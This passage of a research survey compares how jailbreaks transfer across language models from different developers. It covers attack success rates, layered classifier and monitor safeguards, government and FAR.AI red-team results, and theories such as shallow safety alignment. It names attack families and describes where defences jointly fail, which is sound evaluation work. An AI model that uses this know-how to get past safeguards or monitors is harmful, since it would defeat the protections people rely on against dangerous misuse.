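| Request posed as a programming task | 55% | 28% and 80% | 0.11 | 18% |
| Variations on existing jailbreaks | 52% | 1% and 93% | 0.14 | 8% |
| Cipher | 27% | 0.5% and 68% | 0.16 | 4% |

The attack guided by output probabilities succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four. Its low concentration score doesn't show this split, because an attack that works equally well on six models and never on the rest scores 0.17. All four resistant models are closed, and their services may have given the attacker less information about probabilities. If so, the low rates partly reflect restricted access rather than stronger refusals.

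The attack that used several turns of conversation is better evidence of a shared weakness, because it succeeded at least 25% of the time on every model. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers do most of their safety training on short exchanges, which would leave all their models less prepared for long ones. Developers could fix this by changing their training data, as with the very long prompts in many-shot attacks.

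Success rates also varied among models from the same company. The attack that rewrote requests as harmless-looking tasks succeeded about 80% of the time on two of Alibaba's models but never on a third, Qwen2.5-Max. Of the three, only Qwen2.5-Max was available solely through a company service, so a filter may have stopped the attack.

In the separate test of exact transfer, Xu and colleagues made prompts on four source models and tried them unchanged on three other models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. In ten of the 12 source-target pairs, the two models came from different developers. The average transfer rate ranged from 4% for the cipher to 43% for the attack guided by probabilities. All three targets were open-weight models, so the test does not show whether the prompts would have worked on closed ones.

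Most methods did much worse when the prompts were reused than when the researchers ran the whole attack on each model. The success rate for variations on existing jailbreaks, for example, fell from 52% to 8%. The two tests used different target models, so the drop doesn't precisely measure the effect of reusing prompts, but it fits the general finding that techniques transfer better than exact text. Persuasion kept more of its effectiveness than most methods, perhaps because it depends on ordinary language. That would fit Angell and colleagues' finding that plain-language persona prompts transferred better than ciphers.

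Xu and colleagues also report a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the rate on the source. This ratio averaged more than 1 for three of the 13 attacks. For one of the three it was 2.6, although that attack's prompts succeeded on the targets only 11% of the time. A high ratio can mean just that the source was hard to break. If an attack works on 2% of requests to a resistant source and 10% of requests to a weaker target, the ratio is 5, even though the attack usually fails on both.

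From these results, Xu and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit "common generative priors rather than model-specific flaws", meaning that all language models have learned to cooperate and to continue text in a likely way. These shared tendencies may well explain why most of the attacks worked to some extent on most models, but not why the average success rate over all 13 attacks was 62% on Mistral's model and only 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini.

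### Attacks made on one Qwen model

In *JailBound* (November 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested exact transfer to closed models. They used an automated search to make attacks on one open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and tried the resulting text on 45 others. They ran two variants of the search, with 169 attacks from each, and averaged the results.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
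|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20.8% | Claude Opus 4.5: 17.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 29.5% | GPT-5.1: 32.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 36.2% | Gemini 3 Pro: 47.5% |

None of these was its developer's newest model when the study appeared. In the table, a developer's newer model was not reliably safer than its older one. With 169 attacks, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the small differences between Anthropic's two models and between OpenAI's two may be due to chance. The increase for Google is larger.

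The rates of 17.5% to 47.5% on closed models are weaker evidence of exact transfer than they appear, because they may consist mostly of ordinary jailbreaks that would have worked without any search. The search started from prompts that were already jailbreaks, written by another model, and Wu and colleagues give no results for those starting prompts on the closed models. On Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, the starting prompts succeeded 23.8% of the time and the finished attacks 24.0%, so the search on Qwen added almost nothing that transferred. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, the rate rose from 21.4% to 41.2%.

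The attacks transferred only slightly better to the source model's relatives than to other open-weight models. The average rate was 48% on the ten other Qwen models and 46% on the 26 open-weight models outside the Qwen family. Across all 45 targets, the highest rate was 68%, on a version of OpenChat, and the lowest was 17.5%, on Claude Opus 4.5. Closed models mostly had lower rates than open ones, possibly because of filters, but the average rate on Google's closed Gemini models was no lower than on its open Gemma models.

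The search variant that was weaker on the source model transferred better to all 45 targets. Making an attack as strong as possible on one model may fit it too closely to that model's quirks. Zou and colleagues tried to avoid this in 2023 by searching on several models at once.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The judges saw only the model's answer, not the request, so they could not check whether the answer was on topic. Also, in the results for attacks made directly on each open model, the two search variants differ by exactly 14.4 percentage points for 21 of 37 models, which is hard to explain if each rate was measured separately. Until someone repeats the study, the broad ranking of developers deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

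Any test that relies on a single source may also favour some developers over others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, includes prompt injection tests that Gray Swan ran with an automated attacker. The report advises caution in comparing models, partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. This training may have made the attacker better at finding Claude's weaknesses than those of other models, which would make rival models look safer than they are.

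### How much works everywhere, and how far developers differ

These studies used different attacks, requests and judges, so their rates are not directly comparable. The gap between the most and least resistant models within each study is easier to compare.

| Test | Most resistant | Least resistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 requests in verse, by developer | Anthropic, 5% | DeepSeek, 72% | 14 |
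| Second agent competition, by model | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% | 17 |
| Average of 13 attacks, by model | o1-mini, 17% | Mistral 7B, 62% | 4 |
| Attacks made on Qwen, by model | Claude Opus 4.5, 17.5% | OpenChat 3.6, 68% | 4 |

Each model in the table was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack in these studies worked well on every model. The two poems that each worked on 21 of 25 models came closest, along with the multi-turn conversations that succeeded at least a quarter of the time on all ten models.

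Anthropic's models were the most resistant in three of the four tests in the table, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found Claude models the most robust in the 2025 competition. If luck or a particular judge had produced the differences, the ranking should have changed more from one test to the next. However, the agreement is weaker evidence because the tests often included the same models. Three of the four covered Claude 4.5 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

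Which model is more vulnerable can also depend on the attack. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same average attack success rate, at 23% and 24%. But variations on existing jailbreaks worked on 64% of requests to Gemini and 1% of requests to Claude, while rewriting requests as harmless-looking tasks worked on 27% for Gemini and 80% for Claude, which suggests that each company had defended better against a different attack.

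## 2025 to 2026: how far developers' safeguards came to differ

Tests of closed models usually measure a company's external safeguards together with the model's own refusals. From 2025, some companies invested heavily in these safeguards while others did less. The gap between services became so wide that testers began to measure it in hours of expert work or in dollars.

### Layers around the model

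A company can check a conversation at several points. An input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. An activation classifier checks the model's internal representations, rather than the text, for patterns that tend to precede a harmful answer. Some companies also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which users usually don't see in full.

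When a model has several layers of safeguards, one prompt has to get past all of them. If an attacker disguises a request so that the input classifier doesn't recognise it, the model must still be able to decode it, and the output classifier can catch an answer in plain English. The attacker therefore has to get the answer disguised too, without making it useless. Even then, an activation classifier may catch the attack, because the model has to decode the request internally to give a useful answer.

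In an invented example, a jailbreak gets past the input classifier on 20% of requests, the model's own refusal on 50% and the output classifier on 20%. If the layers fail independently, it succeeds on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2% of requests. But the layers can miss the same attacks, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared faults.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company screens all conversations with GPT-5.6 in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model reasons about whether to block them. On the two larger models, Sol and Terra, activation classifiers can also pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI tested the two-step system on deliberately difficult examples and reported how many it caught.

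| Domain | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The card doesn't define "overall", but that figure is higher than the other two in both rows, so it presumably counts examples caught by either check. In biology, the check on prompts missed 12.3% of examples and the check on answers missed 10.3%. If these misses were independent, both checks would miss about 1.3% of the examples, but they missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, both checks missed 19.4%, compared with the 5.1% expected if misses were independent. Joint misses were about four times as common as expected in both domains. Some examples are evidently hard for both checks, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, so a second check helps less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

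Even so, the safeguards can make a large difference. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and tested the best one on a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI added further mitigations. Since Sol did the tasks readily when nothing blocked it, nearly all the resistance in this test came from outside the model.

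OpenAI calls the GPT-5.6 safeguards its most robust yet, but without the external layers, Sol gave acceptable answers to 94.3% of the most serious biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, though it also refused far fewer harmless biology requests. A company can therefore make its service harder to jailbreak even as the model itself becomes slightly more likely to answer dangerous requests.

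### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic published its first detailed results for this kind of defence in January 2025. It wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it called a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. It then trained an input and an output classifier on these examples. To cover a new kind of misuse, the company could revise the list and generate more examples.

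Anthropic tested the classifiers with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. An earlier version had withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks by people, but it refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public challenge that February, four people passed all eight levels against a version that refused fewer harmless requests, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

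The model was the same in both conditions, so the drop from 86% to 4.4% came entirely from the classifiers. This drop is larger than many of the differences between companies' models in earlier tests. The model itself remained vulnerable, and most of the attempts succeeded when Anthropic removed the classifiers.

A successor, published in January 2026, was designed to use less computing. Its classifiers judge an answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. Classifiers that use little computing, including some that use the model's internal representations, screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic reported that this took a fortieth of the computing needed to run its large classifier on every exchange, and that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It also reported strong protection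 against universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of attack testing.

These are a developer's figures for its own product, and they cover only the narrow set of dangerous topics that the classifiers were built to block. But they show that good protection no longer requires a company to refuse many harmless requests or pay a quarter more for computing. Most companies without such classifiers have therefore either not built them yet or decided not to.

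### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the safeguards of several leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of this work. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system, counting a jailbreak only if its answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours described by Davies, who works on the institute's tests, is the difference between two leading systems that the institute tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak on the first system, but seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to develop a new one for the second. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. The public jailbreak did not work on the second system, so this was also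 a failure of exact transfer.

Hours of expert time are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. A skilled tester may get lucky, or may start with an advantage from having already broken similar systems. A 40-fold difference is unlikely to be mostly luck, but the report doesn't name the two systems, so outsiders can't check whether they came from the same company.

The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of safeguards, new kinds of safety training and faster repair of reported jailbreaks, rather than to models becoming more capable. Using data from the 2025 agent competition it ran with Gray Swan, it compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition measured attacks on agents rather than universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, so the result may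 not apply to those jailbreaks. Greater capability can also help an attacker, for instance if the model can read a language or code that a weaker monitor can't.

Davies said that on one model, his team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Pretraining and the general post-training recipe were the same in both cases, so the 30-fold difference came from work the company had done on one narrow set of requests. He put the range across different companies' latest models at about 30 minutes to five hours, which is smaller than the range within that one model.

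This also explains why reports about the same model often conflict. A company can truthfully publish strong results on biological misuse while users post offensive or dangerous answers on other topics. The institute found that, even within a single category, some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on these layers. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove the refusals too. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded. The institute found less progress on open models for this reason, although it mentions early evidence that excluding certain harmful material from the training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills.

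Tests by the US government fit this pattern. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared DeepSeek's open-weight models with American ones. A common jailbreaking technique transferred between them at very unequal rates. With it, R1-0528, the most resistant of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI was assessing a foreign competitor of American companies, so agreement from other researchers matters. In the tests with verse by Bisconti and colleagues, DeepSeek's models were also among the least resistant, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's were among the most.

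### The same attacks on four companies' services

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, published the most systematic comparison of safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies: Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. They tested each model through its company's programming interface, along with whatever safeguards the company ran there.

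Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 could carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 added to an attack or changed its form. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 that seemed likely to work. The researchers generally rewrote published prompts instead of copying them, because companies tend to block exact texts that have circulated widely. In their view, the underlying mechanism is what transfers.

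They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly. Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that model and domain if it worked on at least four.
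2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required success on half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

The judge was a small OpenAI model that scored each answer for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. It flagged an answer as harmful only if the answer passed all three tests. On 600 answers that people had labelled, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones.

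With these error rates, the leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks. By the formula that Chouldechova and colleagues use, a jailbreak that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average (0.9 × 0.764 + 0.1 × 0.023), below the 75% threshold. The judge's misses are less likely to explain a complete absence of jailbreaks. When people read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two most resistant companies, they ended up classifying none as a successful jailbreak.

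### Two models that broke and two that held

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

These counts include every jailbreak that was universal in at least one of the five domains. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both sets tended to do best on the same combinations of model and domain, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations. The expert was exploiting known weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

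The costs differed by domain. The next table gives a more careful estimate, which discounts near-duplicates and assumes that an attacker screens each combination cheaply before testing it fully.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
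| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak even on the two weaker models. The UK institute says developers have concentrated their defences on biological misuse. Here too, the result depends on the topic as well as the company.

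FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, not $206. The lower figure seems to be the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. All these amounts assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating real costs.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 0.3% of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random draws would miss every one would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The random test therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, but 0.3% of 100 million combinations would still be 300,000 working jailbreaks. The 500 failed expert-guided attempts make a number that high less likely but can't rule it out.

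### What the same text did on different services

Every service received the same 1,500 attacks, so the results also test exact transfer. Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those total 616, so at least 116 attacks must have been universal on both, though perhaps in different domains. None of the 500 was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

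At the same threshold, exact transfer was strong between two rivals and absent to two others. If success on Grok were independent of success on Gemini, about 180 attacks would still have worked on both (0.77 × 0.46 × 500), so the overlap does not prove that the two share a particular flaw. Timm and colleagues don't report the actual overlap, which could be higher or lower.

They do report how well some single techniques carried over. They calculated each technique's lift by subtracting the success rate of attacks without it from the rate of attacks with it. If attacks succeed 12% of the time with a technique and 7% without it, its lift is five percentage points. Of the six techniques shown as examples, three raised success rates on both Grok and Gemini across the domains. The other three raised them in some cases but had little effect or lowered them in others. Six chosen examples don't show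 how common either pattern is among all 67 techniques.

The comparison can't separate the effects of training from those of filtering, because the researchers saw only what each service returned. They suspect that external safeguards matter most. Anthropic had been running its classifiers since May 2025 and OpenAI had introduced layered defences that July, so both had worked on such safeguards for about a year. According to the announcement, every attack that succeeded belongs to a known class against which other companies already run defences.

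Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either, so the two companies' results did not depend on one fortunate release. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. If all these models share a weakness through their training, SpaceXAI apparently protected one domain against it within a single release without protecting the others.

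### Universal jailbreaks of a model that had none

The finding of no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol seems to contradict OpenAI's system card, published the same month. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model in several rounds before launch and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in each one. Many took only hours to develop. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with no apparent loss of ability.

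FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 attacks in advance, while the institute's experts could learn from each failure and try again. FAR.AI left out methods that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its answers because they cost too much to run on thousands of combinations, though it acknowledged that these methods work best against the strongest models. The institute's experts also had information that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the monitor's reasoning and immediate notice of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

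FAR.AI also tested the model later, in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the institute reported. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. It can therefore be true both that the service resisted a large set of ready-made attacks and that skilled people with privileged information could still break it within hours.

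The same contrast appears with GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it, while the UK AI Security Institute developed one in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

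For transfer, the difference between fixed and adapted attacks matters more than which group was right. A fixed attack that breaks Grok and Gemini but not Claude or GPT shows that companies can limit exact transfer. The experts' success shows that susceptibility is still common across models. Nobody has reported whether a jailbreak that the institute built for GPT-5.6 Sol also works on Claude Fable 5, so the institute's results don't show whether the two companies' safeguards share a flaw.

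### Adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same models, using 7,826 harmful requests on topics from fraud to misinformation. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks, and five models from different developers classified the answers. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five labeled it harmful.

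| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search that responds to the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

On Claude Fable 5, fixed disguises succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, while the adaptive search succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests (5%). This supports the view that FAR.AI found nothing partly because it used only fixed attacks. But the two studies measured different things. Each of Franco's successes was an answer to one request, and an attack that works on one request may be useless for the next. The adaptive search could therefore reach a 5% success rate even if no universal jailbreak exists.

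The adaptive rates also depend on how often the models replied. Claude Opus 4.8 responded to 91% of the attempts in the adaptive search, while Claude Fable 5, the newer model, responded to only 56%. The search succeeded at nearly the same rate on the prompts that drew a response, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Much of Fable 5's advantage under this attack therefore came from not answering. If an external safeguard blocked the replies, the underlying models may have been about equally easy to break, but the response counts alone can't show what stopped the replies.

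Persuasive rewording gave a different result, succeeding on 3.1% of the prompts that drew a response from Claude Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Because these rates exclude prompts that drew no response, they suggest that the models differ in how they respond to an argument, and not just in how much the service blocks.

The newest model was therefore the least resistant to persuasion, even though its developer had the best record in most cross-company tests. For the two kinds of attack that Franco ran on all three models, the combined rates were 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. A newer attacking model wrote the prompts for Claude Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase.

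The three models also failed on largely different topics, although they came from one company and were presumably built in much the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety, followed by cybersecurity. It failed on requests about software exploits and ransomware, where both Fable models had failure rates close to zero. Claude Fable 5.1 failed most often on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, while Claude Fable 5 did worst of the three on misinformation.

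## Competing explanations of a weakness that rivals share

Rival companies' models are vulnerable to some of the same attacks, but some are much harder to break than others. Five explanations each account for part of this: how developers train refusals, a mathematical limit on any model of this kind, the data and methods that companies share, the pressures they all work under, and how much each company chooses to spend on defense. Several could be true at once, but they imply different things about how readily attacks transfer and how hard models are to break.

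### Refusal as a thin layer over pretraining

Wei and colleagues blamed jailbreaks on competing objectives and on gaps in what safety training covers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a more specific claim. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, and they call this shallow safety alignment. ("Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developer intends.)

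The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer has two parts:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without safety training begins a harmful answer 80% of the time and finishes 90% of those it begins. It then gives a complete harmful answer 72% of the time. If safety training cuts the first rate to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the total falls to 0.09%, and the model looks very safe in ordinary tests. But if anything gets the model to begin a harmful answer, it still has a 90% chance of finishing it.

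Qi and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. They compared each chat version with its base version, which has had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. When they began the base model's answer with the first words of a refusal, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. People who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and the base models had evidently learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a model begin with a refusal. Llama 2's chat version began 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases.

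The researchers then gave the base and chat versions the same harmful answers and compared their next-token probabilities at each position. The two versions differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones.

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers usually train models. People who write sample answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own answers, but once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening for training to penalise. Both reasons apply to any company that uses these methods.

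Later papers trace the pattern to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that the training signal fades at later tokens and called this "inherent to autoregressive training". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a proof that safety training that starts from a base model mainly changes the early tokens. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety alignment of current models as "known to be shallow".

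Qi and colleagues also proposed a repair. They fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal, so that the model would learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. They mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B chat | Success before | Success after |
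|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of a harmful answer (shortest tested) | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the start of a harmful answer (longest tested) | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffixes, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changing how randomly the model picks tokens, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The repair hardly affected the model's usefulness. On ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But adversarial suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, and the researchers warned that new attacks might get around the repair.

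The success of such a small repair is also a reason not to blame the paradigm. If 256 examples make refusals much deeper, their depth depends on the training data a developer uses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from training in stages. Compared with standard preference optimization, the staged method roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens in all three models tested, and the gain continued well into the answer.

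*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) questions whether safety is only a few tokens deep. Partway through an answer, the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal activity at that point. This activity differed between harmful and harmless answers, and the difference became clearer as the answers got longer. The model therefore seems to represent the harm internally without acting on it.

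People who blame the usual training recipe can reply that the repairs work because they depart from it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) goes further and argues for building safety into pretraining. But a company that could change the recipe so easily is partly responsible for keeping it.

If the thin layer is the main cause, every model trained in the usual way should be vulnerable to similar attacks that take similar effort. A text that makes one model likely to start complying would have a fair chance of working on another. The topic of the request should make little difference, since the same stock refusal protects every topic. New versions should stay vulnerable until a developer changes the training method.

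### A limit on any such model

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer a more pessimistic explanation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it can't protect a model from every prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

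P is the probability that the model gives to a passage. P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has three conditions:

1. The weight α is greater than zero.
2. Whatever the prompt, the average score of text from P₋ is no higher than some negative number γ.
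3. The two components stay distinct. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ is more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by more than β on average when measured as the logarithm of the ratio.

Then, for any small positive number ε, some prompt makes the whole model's average score fall below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as P₋ does alone. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

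(1 ÷ β) × (log(1 ÷ α) + log(1 ÷ ε) + log 4)

The proof resembles Arora and colleagues' account of many-shot prompting. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds that the model is continuing a text from P₋ by roughly e^β. Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The three logarithms, 20.7, 2.3 and 1.4, add up to 24.4, and dividing by β gives a bound of 2.4 sentences. If the developer makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, the sum grows by only 6.9 and the bound rises to 3.1 sentences.

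Other precautions also lengthen the prompt. If the developer places fixed safety instructions before the user's message, the bound grows in proportion to their length. If the service draws n answers and returns the best-behaved one, the bound grows by (log n) ÷ β. With β at 10, choosing from 1,000 answers adds only 0.7 of a sentence.

Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1 ÷ α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 in Llama models, for behaviours such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Prompts of about three sentences changed the behaviour of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, close to the length the theory predicted. Their estimate of β was about five times as high for the chat model as for its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

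The assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to jailbreaks. It concerns the next sentence the model writes, while serious help with a weapon takes many correct sentences. It assumes that every sentence has a true score and that the model divides into two components that stay distinct, which may not hold for real models. It also leaves out external safeguards.

The theorem also doesn't account for how hard it is to find the prompt. Every combination lock has a sequence that opens it, but a thief needs far longer to find the sequence for ten dials than for three. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't take text directly from a real model's bad component, but reply that prompts from a copy of the model, which they had fine-tuned to misbehave, were enough in their test. However, they could make that copy only because the model's weights were open, and they tested attitudes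 rather than dangerous knowledge that a company guards closely.

This explanation fits the finding that expert testers have broken every system they examined. It would fit equally well however long they had taken, so it allows the effort required to vary by any amount between developers or topics. It also doesn't predict exact transfer, because the theorem covers one model at a time. Later versions could become harder to break, but some working prompt would remain unless the developer removed the behaviour completely, perhaps by keeping the relevant material out of pretraining.

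### Shared data and borrowed outputs

*What Universal Automated Adversarial LLM Attacks Tell Us*, a commentary from the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news media, appeared soon after researchers published the 2023 suffixes. It suggests that models share weaknesses because rivals train on overlapping web data and quietly learn from each other's outputs. It compares chatbots with commercial translation services, whose developers were also fierce competitors, yet very unusual errors in one company's translations often appeared in another's. The commentary gives no measurements.

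*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. The study compared pairs of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, taken from two public leaderboards, and looked at the questions both models got wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
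| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. The researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and about 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Rival companies' models therefore make more similar mistakes as they improve, which fits the idea that their representations are converging.

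A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Such close agreement suggests a common origin that neither company has disclosed, although the answers alone can't prove it.

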